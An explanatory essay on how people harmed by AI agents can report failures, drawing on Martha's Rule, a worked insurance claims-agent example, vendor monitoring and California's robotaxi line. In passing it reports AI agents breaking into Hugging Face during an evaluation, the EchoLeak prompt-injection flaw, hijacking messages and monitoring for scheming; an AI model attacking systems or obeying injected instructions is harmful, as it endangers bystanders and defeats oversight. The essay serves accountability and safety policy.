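# Channels for People Affected by AI Agents to Report Failures

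## AI agents, the people they affect, and the ways to report a failure

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions, such as sending messages, deciding claims or running code, with little step-by-step direction. Those actions often affect people who neither run the agent nor chose it, and these people may be the first to notice when it goes wrong. They can usefully report the failure only if a channel exists, they know about it, and whoever receives the report has the power to act. Hospitals have run such channels for patients and families for about twenty years, and the English one is named after a girl called Martha Mills.

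At the end of July 2021, Martha, who was 13, fell against the handlebar of her bicycle and lacerated her pancreas. King's College Hospital in London treated her for nearly five weeks, which her father describes in *After Martha*, in the London Review of Books. On the Friday before a bank holiday weekend, Martha still had a high fever, and her mother told the duty consultant she feared septic shock while the senior doctors were away. The consultant said she was not worried about sepsis. On the Sunday, a rash spread over Martha's body and her mother raised sepsis again, but a registrar (a senior doctor in training) attributed the rash to a drug reaction. By five that afternoon, Martha's early warning score, which hospitals compute from vital signs so that staff know when to call for help, was eight. Staff at King's were supposed to escalate at a sustained score of four. That evening the consultant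 on call, who had gone home, telephoned the head of intensive care and told him that no bedside review was necessary. Martha collapsed before six the next morning and died within about a day. At the inquest in February 2022, the coroner concluded that she would probably have survived if the hospital had moved her to intensive care earlier.

Her parents noticed the danger, knew whom to tell, and correctly warned them. Her early warning score also indicated danger. But the family had no way to get help from outside a team that had already made up its mind. The head of intensive care recalled the consultant saying that a visit from intensive care staff would only add to the parents' stress. At the inquest, the consultant denied that parental anxiety had played any part in the decision. Whichever account is right, one person decided whether anyone from outside the team would see her.

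People harmed by an AI agent may see the damage while someone else controls the agent. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) mention a booking agent that cancels another passenger's travel. The company behind such an agent can have a complete technical record of what it did, while the passenger has no notice, no reference number for the action and no way to get it corrected. Shi and DiFranzo reviewed 63 public papers and documents about agents for mechanisms that make an agent's actions answerable. Of these, 37 clearly showed records of the agent's activity, and one clearly showed a way for anyone to contest an action. Because they chose documents rich in technical detail and looked only at public material, the count reflects what builders write about, not necessarily what they have built. Still, it suggests that builders give little thought to people in the passenger's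 position.

### Operators, vendors and affected people

Two parties usually stand behind an agent. The operator is the person or organisation that puts it to work and sets its task. The vendor is the company that hosts the AI model on which it runs. They see different things, as Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who Owns This Agent?*: the vendor logs each call to the model and the account that made it, but has no view of what the agent then does in the world, while the operator controls the agent's goals and tools. (An operator that runs a model on its own machines has no separate vendor.)

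An affected person is anyone an agent's actions affect, whether or not they use the agent. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, uses a wider class of "AI subjects" that includes organisations, animals and ecosystems. The narrower class is more useful for reporting channels, and the people in it differ mostly in how much they know.

Users deal with the agent directly, like a customer who asks an airline's service agent to change a booking. They see the exchange and know which company to contact. People an agent makes decisions about, such as claimants, patients and tenants, deal with the operator but may see only the outcome, with no sign that an agent produced it. Bystanders, such as a volunteer whose software project an agent contacts, have no dealings with the operator at all. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) gives the example of someone who receives an email that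 an agent sent for its user, and notes that the recipient may not know an AI system is involved.

Even large, well-equipped bystanders may be unable to tell whose agent affected them. In 2026, AI agents from an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's staff detected and contained the attack, but nothing in the traffic gave them a standard way to identify OpenAI as the vendor. Chocron and colleagues recount that Hugging Face learned the source only when its investigation connected with OpenAI's separate inquiry into odd activity in its own evaluation. A private person who receives a string of strange emails has much less information to work with. The hospital comparison is weakest here, because Martha's parents knew which hospital was treating her.

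### A claims agent that goes wrong

Suppose an insurer uses an AI agent to decide 600 claims a day. For some months the agent decides them well, refusing about 60 a day for good reason. Then it also begins wrongly refusing 2% of all claims, which harms 12 people a day, or 60 in a working week. Each of them gets a letter that looks like any other refusal, and none of them knows about the others. The insurer sees about 72 refusals a day instead of 60. Chance alone could produce that rise on a single day, but hardly for a whole week.

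Harm spread this thinly is easy for an organisation to miss. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that operators and vendors may be unable to detect some incidents of this sort, and that detection then depends entirely on reports from the people affected. The claims agent is a milder case, because an insurer that watched its refusal rate closely would eventually catch the fault, though it is unclear how many people would be harmed first.

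Three terms distinguish the stages of such a failure. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow a system to violate a written or unwritten policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This is the broadest term and includes problems that have not yet harmed anyone. A hazard is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, and an incident is a real event that has resulted in harm, loss or a breach of policy. If the claims agent misreads one hospital's invoices, the misreading is a flaw. Letting the agent refuse claims without anyone checking creates a hazard, and the first wrongful refusal is an incident.

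Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether harm must have occurred. As Sidhu and colleagues show, the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, defines an AI incident by harm that has happened, and the European Union's AI Act does the same for what it calls a "serious incident". The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, also accepts near misses. If a clerk caught a wrongful refusal before it caused harm, the claimant could therefore report it to the database, but it would not meet the Act's definition.

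### Urgent lines, incident reports and complaints

A flag is any message in which an affected person reports that an agent may have failed. Where the flag goes matters a lot, and the aftermath of Martha's death shows how much the destinations can differ.

An urgent line is only for asking someone who can intervene to review a case now. If Martha's mother had had one that Sunday, her call could have brought a clinician from outside the liver team to the bedside within hours. The head of intensive care told the coroner that such a review would have led to Martha's admission, "without a doubt, 100 per cent".

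An incident report is an account of a failure sent so that others can learn from it or find a pattern. The hospital's own investigation into Martha's death served that purpose. Her parents supplied a timeline, and an intensive-care consultant interviewed staff and studied the notes. The report reached the hospital's management and the family at the start of 2022, about four months after she died. It identified at least five occasions when it would have been appropriate to move her to intensive care or have an intensive-care doctor review her. It recommended changes for future patients and deliberately did not look for individual mistakes.

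A complaint is a request that a named body put right a wrong done to the person complaining. In March 2022, Martha Mills's parents wrote to the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the United Kingdom, about three of the doctors involved. Pilling (2025) reported the outcome in June 2025, more than three years later, in *Consultant should have referred Martha Mills to intensive care, tribunal rules*. Their letter fits this definition only loosely, because the Council's job is to judge whether a doctor is fit to practise, and the parents also wanted answers about how their daughter had died.

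A claimant whom the agent has wrongly refused could use an urgent line to reach a manager who can overrule or pause the agent, file an incident report with a shared database, and complain to the insurer's complaints office or the regulator above it. Someone whose operation is next Tuesday needs the manager, because the other two routes may do a great deal of good but probably won't help in time.

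### From failure to remedy

Any flag has to go through the same five steps. Somebody has to notice that something is wrong, trace the action to the operator responsible (researchers call this attribution), and report it. The recipient then has to separate the flag from mistaken and trivial ones, and someone has to act on it. Martha's parents had no trouble with the first three steps, but the process failed at sorting and acting. A bystander may well be unable to trace the action to an operator.

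Losses compound along the chain. If four in five flags survive each of the five steps, only about a third (0.8 to the fifth power) lead to a remedy. That may be all that matters for a single patient, but a faulty agent repeats its mistake, so one flag that gets all the way through can protect everyone who comes after. In this respect, the odds are better for AI agents than the hospital evidence suggests, provided the recipient treats the flag as a sign of a fault in the agent. An insurer that only pays the one claim doesn't help the other 11 people affected that day or the 12 affected the next.

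Three measures show how well a channel works. Uptake is the share of people who know of the channel and use it, out of all those who could. In the claims agent example, 60 people are wrongly refused each week. If uptake is 5% and people decide independently whether to flag, about three of them will do so, and the chance that at least one does is 95%, so even low uptake can be enough to expose a repeated fault. Signal quality is how often flags are right, and how often they show what other checks missed. The insurer also correctly refuses 300 claims a week, and if 5% of those claimants flag too, the three sound flags arrive among 15 unsound ones. Responsiveness is whether, and how fast, the body that receives a flag acts on it. In this example, another 12 people are wrongly refused for each day of delay.

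### The hospital schemes and four views

Hospitals have tried the urgent line as family-activated rapid response, which lets patients or relatives call for an urgent clinical review themselves. Déom, Welch and Vindrola-Padros (2026), in *Patient and family activated escalation systems*, identified 22 such systems and note that they often grew out of a family's campaign after an avoidable death. Lewis Blackman, aged 15, died of an undiagnosed perforated ulcer after chest surgery in a South Carolina teaching hospital. In an account for the Patient Safety Movement Foundation, one of his parents recalls asking for an attending physician, the senior doctor in charge, and getting another trainee. South Carolina's *Lewis Blackman Hospital Patient Safety Act* (2005) then required hospitals to give patients a way to call for help themselves at any hour. In the same year, the UPMC Shadyside hospital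 in Pennsylvania started Condition Help, which the University Times, in *New UPMC system likely to reduce errors* (2006), called the first program of its kind in the country. In Queensland, Ryan Saunders died in 2007 of an undiagnosed streptococcal infection, and his parents felt that staff had not acted on their concerns in time. The state launched Ryan's Rule in 2013 and, according to Queensland Health's *Development of Ryan's Rule*, had it running in all 114 acute public hospitals by May 2015, with a single phone number. The Patient Safety Commissioner's *Introducing Ryan's Rule, the forerunner of Martha's Rule* describes it as the basis of Martha's Rule, the English scheme that lets families request a rapid review. The BBC reported in *Martha's rule rolled out to all acute hospitals in England* that 143 hospital sites began piloting the English scheme in April 2024.

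People disagree about whether AI agents need something similar, and there are four main views on who should catch their failures. Some would leave detection to operators and vendors, who hold the logs and can stop an agent without waiting for a complaint. Others, whose view is closest to the hospital schemes, would give affected people an urgent line to someone who can intervene while the harm is still reversible. A third group would pool reports from many people and operators, because a fault that looks like bad luck in one case can show up as a pattern across hundreds. A fourth would put an outside body with legal powers in charge, arguing that an operator can ignore any report it isn't forced to answer.

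## The case for leaving detection to operators and vendors

The case for leaving detection to operators and vendors is that they see far more than the people affected, can check it quickly with software, and can stop the agent themselves. An insurer, for example, can read every decision its claims agent makes, along with the documents the agent used and the steps it took. A claimant, who reads only the letter she is sent, may take a correct refusal for a mistake or accept a wrong one because it sounds official. She also can't compare her case with the other 599 the agent decided that day.

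OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example of that power. The company internally tested a model designed for long-running tasks, saw kinds of failure that its earlier tests had missed, and paused access. It then built new tests based on those failures. Outsiders can't do any of this. Even Hugging Face needed OpenAI's inquiry to learn whose agents had broken in.

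The public rarely knows how many decisions an AI system makes, as Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. A rise in reported harm may therefore mean that the system has become more dangerous, or only that more people use it or that journalists have taken an interest. The insurer, by contrast, has the total as well as the number of refusals, and knows that it refused 72 of 600 claims.

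### How operators and vendors watch an agent

Monitoring usually works in layers, because only checks that need little computing power can cover everything. In an arrangement that Sidhu and colleagues describe, fast filters and classifiers (models that sort text into categories) could check what goes into and comes out of the claims agent while it handles a claim. They might hold back a letter that quotes another patient's records. If one of them flags a session, a slower classifier examines it with more computing power and may clear it. Other software periodically reviews the pooled logs of all sessions, where it can find problems that no single session reveals, such as a jump in refusals for one hospital's patients.

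Someone then has to discard the false alarms and rank the real failures by severity, so that the worst reach the right staff first. Sidhu and colleagues warn that this work grows with the system. A more sensitive filter catches more failures, but staff also spend more time on false alarms.

AI can also do some of the sorting. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the layers of the company's current internal system: probes on the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it works), a model that reviews what the agent did, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response.

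The best evidence for this view comes from OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade publication, the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as others they had not. It covered tens of millions of coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many because staff were deliberately provoking the agents. No real conversation reached the highest level, reserved for rare failures such as coherent scheming, where a model secretly pursues its own aims.

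So the people who reported problems found nothing the monitor had missed. But they were employees, who could watch the agents work and report problems internally. The comparison didn't include anyone who, like a claimant, saw only the result of an agent's work. The checks also came after the agent had acted, which is soon enough to correct code but may be too late to recall a letter.

### Finding patterns without reading conversations

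Pooled logs contain much private information, so vendors have looked for ways to study them without having staff read people's conversations. Anthropic, the vendor of the Claude models, built an early example called *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). Clio uses a model to record a few attributes of each conversation, such as its topic. It converts each topic description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups similar ones with k-means, a standard method that assigns each item to the nearest of a fixed number of centres. A model writes a title and summary for each group, and Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy for analysts to browse.

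To protect privacy, Clio instructs the model to leave private details out of its summaries, discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and removes any group whose summary still contains private information in a final check. On 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics, Clio was 94% accurate at recovering the categories, against 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

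Clio can find misuse that looks harmless in any single conversation. It found a large group of conversations from many accounts, all asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of them broke Anthropic's rules individually, but staff investigated, concluded that the accounts were working together, and removed them. For safety work like this, Anthropic drops the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and lets a small number of authorised staff trace results back to accounts. Dropping the minimum size matters for affected people because a minimum can hide a fault that harms only a few. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from Clio's summaries, gives a group of fewer than 50 chats as an example of what the system would discard.

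*Urania* (2025) offers stronger protection through differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change the output. This is good for users, but a summary that barely changes when one person's data is removed can't reveal that person's case.

Another successor method looks for failures directly. OpenAI has models search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood got worse, then judge whether the assistant did something wrong (Sheahan, 2026, *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*). Conversations with these signs were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of the company's written rules for its models. In one, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete selected data, ran it, and lost everything. Sheahan notes that the mistake would have been hard to detect if the user hadn't come back and described it.

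In another conversation, the assistant polished a message asking someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The models found this conversation only because the user seemed distressed, which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch". They had nothing to detect from the person who would receive the message, who took no part in the conversation. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio likewise analyses conversations and not their effects in the world, and that it isn't useful for finding rare failures, however serious.

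### Working out why an agent failed

When an affected person does notice a failure first, it still usually takes an insider to explain it. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort the possible causes into three groups. System factors are built into the agent: its training data and learning methods, its standing instructions, and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors belong to the particular job, such as an unclear task, a broken tool or a web page with malicious instructions. Cognitive errors are failures to notice an input, understand it, choose a sensible action or carry that action out. (The term describes behaviour and doesn't assume that the agent thinks as a person does.)

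One wrongful refusal could involve all three. Suppose a hospital starts putting treatment codes on the second page of its invoices, and the scaffolding passes only the first page to the model. The agent then takes the missing code to mean that the policy doesn't cover the treatment. The claimant gets a letter that says "not covered", with nothing to show that the agent never received the second page.

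To test an explanation like this, an investigator needs activity logs that contain the agent's instructions, the information it received, its written reasoning and its actions. The investigator also needs documentation of the system's exact version and any recent changes, access to the system to rerun the case, and records of what each tool could do and what errors it returned.

Outsiders rarely have an agent's logs or the details of its system, because the logs contain personal data and companies keep the details confidential. Public incident databases rely on news articles and voluntary submissions. Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Public advisories describe what happened but leave out the information that would show why the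 assistant followed those instructions.

Vendors also keep records for only a limited time. Anthropic, for instance, stores inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detects a breach of its usage policies. If a claimant questions a refusal after six weeks, the vendor may have deleted its copy, although the insurer may have kept its own.

All this makes a strong case for having operators and vendors diagnose failures, but it doesn't show that they will notice failures or tell anyone about them. Ezell and colleagues point out that outsiders can't check an analysis that stays inside a company, and that companies have poor incentives to share some of their findings. Some companies share voluntarily. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. But unless the law requires a report, the company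 chooses what to publish.

### Who reported 38.3% of the incidents?

Sidhu and colleagues cite a finding that humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services. This seems to count heavily against relying on automated monitoring. The figure comes from *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), in which Chen, Yan and colleagues examined Microsoft's internal records from June 2020 to February 2024. They collected hundreds of thousands of incidents that staff had resolved or contained, all connected with services such as Azure OpenAI, through which customers use OpenAI's models. In an equal number of incidents from Microsoft's other cloud services, humans had reported only 13.7%.

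The study describes these people as "such as engineers and customers" and doesn't give the number of each. The engineers are on the vendor's side, and a customer who builds a claims agent on Azure OpenAI is an operator. Some of the customers may have been ordinary users, but the study doesn't identify anyone in the position of a refused claimant. The 38.3% therefore shows that automated monitors missed a lot, but it is almost no evidence of whether the public would have caught what they missed.

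Most of the incidents were also unlike a wrongful refusal. Of the serious incidents the researchers studied in depth, 49.8% involved degraded performance, such as slow or failing services, and 35.7% were failed deployments. In the remaining 14.5%, the model ran normally but returned bad output, or a content filter malfunctioned. Chen and colleagues note that users often identify and report this last kind.

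Supporters of operator-side detection can fairly reply that the services were young. Nearly half (45.9%) were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service. The 13.7% for other cloud services may be a better guide to what mature monitoring can achieve. Automated reports also went to the right team first time in 90.7% of cases and led to faster fixes, but 11.0% of them were false alarms, compared with 6.6% of human reports.

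Neither percentage reveals how many failures escaped everyone, because the records include only incidents that somebody or something detected.

### Failures that look normal in a log

One of the Microsoft monitors raised an alert when more than 4% of calls to a service failed within an hour. A wrongful refusal of a claim wouldn't trigger it. The agent reads the claim, decides and sends a well-written letter with a plausible reason, so the log records a completed task.

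Other harm isn't recorded in the log. The insurer's records may end with the letter and not show that the claimant cancelled an operation because she couldn't pay for it. Even when traces exist, they may be spread across the operator, the vendor and other companies, and Sidhu and colleagues note that none of these companies can see every sign of harm.

Harm spread over many people does show up in the totals, but it can take a long time. If an insurer watches only the totals, a rarer error harms more people before anyone notices it. The claims agent normally refuses about 60 of 600 claims a day, and chance alone typically moves that number by about seven (the square root of 600 × 0.1 × 0.9). Suppose the insurer investigates once the extra refusals reach twice the typical chance variation. If the agent wrongly refuses 2% of claims, the extra refusals grow by 12 a day, while chance variation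 grows only with the square root of the number of days. The fault stands out after about a day and a half, when it has harmed 18 people. If the agent wrongly refuses 0.2% of claims, the fault takes about 150 working days to stand out, and by then it has harmed 180 people.

The operators' best reply is that they can check individual decisions as well as totals. If the insurer rechecked ten refusals a day, it would find one of those rarer errors about once a week, after roughly six wrongful refusals. An AI reviewer could recheck every refusal. Sheahan's results suggest that such reviewers are improving. In a test on conversations labelled by human experts, GPT-5 was better than OpenAI's older o3 model at finding real failures without raising false alarms, and o3 was better than o1.

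Operators would still have to do the checking. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the published safety policies of 11 AI companies. Six explicitly described monitoring their systems' outputs, while the other five were vague. The companies' actual practice may be better than their policies, but they specialize in AI, and an ordinary insurer probably has less expertise.

Even a perfect reviewer can judge only what is in the file. If the hospital sent the wrong invoice, the refusal may be consistent with the file but still mistaken, and the claimant may be the only person who could know. The insurer could catch some of these errors by phoning a sample of the people it refuses, but it would then be relying on affected people to detect the failure.

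## The case for an urgent line to someone who can intervene

A claimant who knows that her hospital sent the wrong invoice can correct the mistake only if she reaches someone who can change the decision on her claim before her operation. The argument for an urgent line is that the people nearest a failure sometimes see it first, but the usual way to report it goes through the people whose judgement is in question. If both claims are true, anyone who notices a failure needs a way to bypass those people and reach someone who can act at once.

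Martha Mills's last Sunday illustrates both. Her father recalls in the London Review of Books that the nurse who knew her best took the rash as a clear sign that she was getting worse, while the registrar thought a drug had caused it. That night, her mother told the nurses that Martha was drinking a lot of water and always wanted more, but no doctor saw her for more than twelve hours. Although the registrar could have insisted on intensive care, he followed the ward's strict protocol and deferred to the consultant, whom he phoned twice at home. The liver team also tended to see a referral to intensive care as a failure, so asking the ward for an outside review was in effect asking its doctors to admit failure.

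The first premise is open to challenge, because relatives may worry most about plainly very ill patients whom staff are already watching. *Martha's Rule: a policy critique* (Sara, Walker and Welch, 2026) argues that a patient's concern matters only if it adds something to the existing warning systems, early enough to change the outcome. Figures in NHS England's *Martha's Rule* suggest that concerns often do add something, since most calls about deteriorating patients were about people whose early warning scores wouldn't have triggered a review. The premise looks safer with AI agents, since a claimant may know something that isn't in the insurer's file.

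Critics also doubt that a new route would have saved Martha. King's already recognised that parents' concerns should prompt a review, and Sara and colleagues attribute the failure to teams not acting on what they knew. Graham, Hanson and colleagues (2025), in *Getting rights right*, likewise argue that the lack of a right to a second opinion can't by itself explain her death.

They are right that a phone number won't fix a ward's hierarchy. But an urgent line is meant for places where the hierarchy is still a problem, and it can work there if the person who answers is outside it. The hospital needs to have such a person. King's had a critical care outreach team, whose doctors and nurses visit very sick patients on ordinary wards, but it served only adults, so it would not have been there to answer a call from Martha's ward. When NHS England chose hospitals to pilot its scheme, it required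 them to have an outreach team covering all adult wards around the clock (Thana, Fylan and colleagues, 2026, *National formative evaluation of the implementation of Martha’s Rule*).

### How Martha's Rule works

Martha's Rule has three parts, and NHS trusts, which run England's public hospitals, have until 31 March 2027 to put them all in place.

NHS England's *Martha's Rule: core standards* requires staff to ask patients at least once a day how they feel and whether they are getting better or worse, using fixed wording and a fixed set of answers. Relatives can answer for a very young child or a patient with dementia. Staff still have to interpret the answers, because some patients play down their symptoms and others report distress without getting physically worse.

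If a patient seems to be getting worse and their own team isn't responding, any member of staff can also ask a different team to review them. A nurse who doubts a registrar's explanation of a rash can ask for that review without having to persuade him first.

The third part opens the same route to patients, families and carers. The hospital must keep it available at all times and advertise it. Martha's Rule is for a patient who may be getting worse now, which makes it different from a second opinion, in which another clinician considers a diagnosis or treatment plan.

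King's College Hospital, in *Martha's Rule*, encourages relatives who are worried about a patient to speak to the ward nurse or doctor first. If they are still worried, they ring a 24-hour number and give the patient's name and ward, a brief description of the concern, their relationship to the patient and their contact details. The outreach team assesses every call and, "where appropriate", sends a doctor or nurse to the bedside.

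Under the NHS England standards, the reviewer must not be directly responsible for the patient's care. The reviewer considers both the specific concern and the patient's general condition, and must be able to deal with the problem or quickly bring in someone who can. The hospital then tells the caller what it found and did. NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) sorts the results of calls about deterioration into three groups: advice with no change in care, a change of treatment on the ward (such as a scan or antibiotics), and a transfer (such as to intensive care).

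Many callers have a different problem, such as a delayed test or poor communication. Sara and colleagues worry that these calls will take outreach staff away from the sickest patients. Croydon Health Services, a hospital trust, addresses this in *Call for Concern* by letting callers choose between the outreach team and a patient advice service, which deals with matters like difficulty getting an update.

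The scheme's main weakness on paper is response time. The national standards call for reviews to start promptly but set no limit in minutes. Frimley Health's *Who are the Rapid Response Team?* asks callers who reach voicemail to leave a message or try again a little later, which is a lot to expect of a parent who thinks a child is in danger.

### Calling the team directly or asking ward staff

In their review of 35 studies, Déom and colleagues distinguish two designs for these hospital schemes. In direct designs, patients or relatives contact an outside response team themselves. In proxy designs, they tell ward staff, who should then escalate for them. Proxy designs differ from an ordinary conversation with a nurse because a written policy gives the family the right to trigger the escalation.

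Most of the schemes offer a direct route, usually by phone, though one English scheme gives patients a buzzer. Others go through an intermediary. Ryan's Rule in Queensland, for example, has used a state hotline that passes the call to a contact at the hospital, who arranges a clinical review. A phone line doesn't guarantee independence. In one Canadian scheme, patients and families could call for help, but the patient's own clinician responded.

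Direct calls get past a team that has stopped listening. They can also feel like an accusation, and many patients and relatives fear damaging their relationship with the people treating them. Proxy designs feel less confrontational, because a worried mother is only answering a nurse's question. But the nurse then has to persuade a doctor, who may have to persuade another, and a busy or deferential member of staff may not pass the concern on. In four studies of proxy designs, patients and families doubted that staff would act on their concerns. Some staff worried that colleagues would judge them for escalating on a family's behalf.

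Martha's Rule combines the two, with the daily question as a proxy route and the phone number as a direct one. This seems sensible, since a patient who answers "worse" three days running has a reason to ring that doesn't depend on her confidence. Déom and colleagues call for research on whether such routine questions make people more willing to escalate.

### An urgent line for AI agents

An insurer could copy the daily question by listing in each refusal letter the facts its agent relied on, such as the treatment code and operation date, and asking the claimant whether they are correct. This would catch a wrong invoice without anyone having to accuse the insurer. An agent that emails strangers could end each message with a similar question and a contact number.

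The staff route would be for people who work alongside the agent. A call-centre worker who hears the same odd story from two claimants should be able to ask for a review without the claims manager's permission.

Deciding who should answer the line is harder. The reviewer under Martha's Rule works for the same hospital as the ward team, so they are independent of the team but not of the institution. That may be enough in a hospital, where an outreach nurse gains little by leaving a dying patient on the wrong ward. At an insurer, however, wrongful refusals save the whole company money. Moving the line from the operator to the vendor would do little to make it independent, because the vendor earns money when the agent runs and could lose a customer by interfering.

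The insurer could still separate the reviewer from the people who run the agent. The reviewer could report to the board instead of the head of claims, receive no bonus for low payouts, and have authority to act without asking the claims department. An outside firm might be more independent, but the insurer would be paying it too. If an AI system answers the calls, it should be able to recheck the facts with the claimant or the hospital. A second copy of the claims agent reading the same incomplete file would probably make the same mistake.

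The reviewer also needs power over the agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes an "oversight layer" with two parts: a monitoring system that detects when someone should step in, and an interface through which that person can reject an action or give the agent more information. The paper mentions users, managers and trusted automated systems as possible overseers. An urgent line would let affected people help detect problems, and the reviewer could then use the interface to pause the agent or hand a case to a person.

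### Undoing what an agent has done

Pausing an agent doesn't undo harm it has already done. Chan and colleagues propose rollbacks, meaning tools that void or undo an agent's actions, along with interfaces that let people carry out or request the reversal. Banks already void fraudulent payments, and social media companies take down posts. For agents, the paper cites an experimental system that can return to a previously saved state.

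With the claims agent, a rollback might work as follows. Before each decision, the software saves the state of the claim (open, with no letter sent and no payment made). It then records everything the agent does. If the reviewer orders a rollback, the software restores the claim to "open" and cancels any instruction that hasn't yet taken effect. It can't unsend a letter, so it has to send the claimant a correction, and the hospital as well if the hospital received a copy. The software can do this for one claim or for every claim the agent decided after a certain date.

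Rollbacks would also help bystanders. If someone's agent spread a message that hijacked other agents, whoever ran the messaging system could withdraw the message before it hijacked more. A rollback tool is useful even to the first company that builds one, unlike a shared identification scheme for agents, which is useful only if other parties recognise it.

However, businesses may resist having to reverse transactions, since a shop that can't tell how many orders will stand finds it hard to plan its stock. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments may need to step in, as the United States did when it gave consumers the right to dispute fraudulent credit card charges.

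Easy reversal also creates moral hazard, because developers and users who expect someone else to fix mistakes have less reason to prevent them. Chan and colleagues suggest handling this through insurance terms that make users pay a premium or part of the cost of each reversal. For affected people, the important thing is that the operator pays, because a wrongly refused claimant shouldn't have to buy insurance against somebody else's agent.

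### California's line for robotaxis

California already requires an urgent line for one kind of AI agent, the driverless car. In January 2023, San Francisco's transportation authority described a series of 9-1-1 calls about driverless cars that blocked traffic or drove erratically. Some of the unplanned stops lasted for hours, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). After the city's public safety officials raised concerns, the legislature passed a law requiring the line, which took effect on 1 July 2026.

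The law, as given in Counsel Stack's *California § 38751* (2024), is much more exact than the hospital standards. A company must staff a dedicated phone line whenever one of its driverless cars is on a public road. A human operator who knows what all the cars are doing must answer within 30 seconds. The operator must be able to immobilise a car, let an official move it, or move it as the official directs. A voice link in the car gives officials beside it the same access, also within 30 seconds.

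An official can also order a company's cars to leave or avoid an area, and the company must pass the order to its fleet within two minutes. The official decides how long the order lasts and can extend it, according to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*. For most vehicles, the state won't renew or expand a company's permit unless the company certifies that it meets these requirements.

The line is only for emergency officials, such as police officers, firefighters and dispatchers. A resident whose street is blocked has to call 9-1-1 and rely on a dispatcher to pass the problem on, much as a patient in a proxy scheme relies on a nurse.

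Officials also get more power than Martha's Rule gives a parent. A parent's call leads to an assessment, and a clinician decides what to do, whereas a firefighter can have the car moved. Giving everyone that power would invite misuse. In 2023, activists in San Francisco found they could immobilise driverless cars by placing traffic cones on their hoods. If anyone could stop an insurer's agent with a phone call, someone with a grudge would soon do it. It is better to promise public callers a fast review by a person who can stop the agent.

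How quickly someone should respond depends on the harm. Thirty seconds makes sense for a car blocking a fire engine. An insurer might promise that a person will answer within a few minutes and decide the same day whether to suspend a refusal of coverage, or sooner if the treatment can't wait.

### The claims agent with an urgent line

Suppose the insurer prints the line's number on every refusal letter. On Thursday, a woman reads that her operation, scheduled for the following Tuesday, is "not covered". She rings and gives her claim number, the date of the operation and the name of the procedure, which her policy lists. The reviewer finds that the agent never received the page of the hospital's invoice that shows the treatment code.

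The reviewer suspends the refusal and gives the claim to a human assessor, who approves it on Friday. That solves the woman's problem, but the missing page could affect anyone whose hospital uses the same kind of invoice. The reviewer searches for similar refusals, finds dozens, and stops the agent from refusing any more claims with that kind of invoice until engineers have fixed the fault. She then reverses the earlier refusals and reopens the claims. If the agent has been wrongly refusing 12 people a day for ten working days, this helps about 120 people, most of whom never called.

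The line wouldn't need many staff. At 5% uptake, the reviewer would get about 18 calls a week, including unfounded ones. At half an hour per call, that is nine hours of work.

The line detects faults sooner than watching totals does, but later than rechecking decisions. In the rarer fault, the agent wrongly refuses 0.2% of claims, or about six people a week. With 5% uptake, an average of 20 people are wrongly refused before the first of them rings, which takes about 17 working days. During that time, the reviewer also hears from about 50 people whose refusals were correct. The fault would harm 180 people before being detected if the insurer watched only its totals, and about six if it rechecked ten refusals a day.

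An insurer that can afford to recheck decisions at random should do so as well as running an urgent line. The line is most valuable for mistakes that don't show in the file and for people who can't wait for the next random check.

### When pausing an agent does harm

Critics of urgent lines can point out that an agent that fails some people usually serves many others well. Even with the 2% fault, the claims agent decides 588 of its 600 daily claims correctly and approves 528 of them. If the reviewer had stopped it altogether, those 528 people would have waited for money the insurer owed them, and some may have had operations on Tuesday too.

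A self-driving car can fail by stopping. When a power cut put traffic lights out in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis stopped on the roads. California now makes companies report how long each immobilised car stood in a traffic lane and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. A line that could only stop cars would sometimes make things worse, which is presumably why the law also requires the power to move them.

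California's regulators had a similar problem with whole fleets. Until April 2026, their only formal sanction was to suspend or revoke a company's permit. In August 2023, after cars run by Cruise had blocked emergency responders and one had collided with a fire engine, the regulators instead arranged for the company to halve its fleet voluntarily. According to the California State Assembly, the new rules let them restrict the number of cars, the area, the hours or the driving conditions, or require a person in the vehicle.

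An insurer's reviewer needs the same range of options. She might pause only refusals, or only those for one hospital's patients, while the agent keeps approving claims. Even a narrow pause means that staff have to check the held letters and people with invalid claims wait longer for an answer. But a few days' wait for a correct refusal usually matters much less than a cancelled operation.

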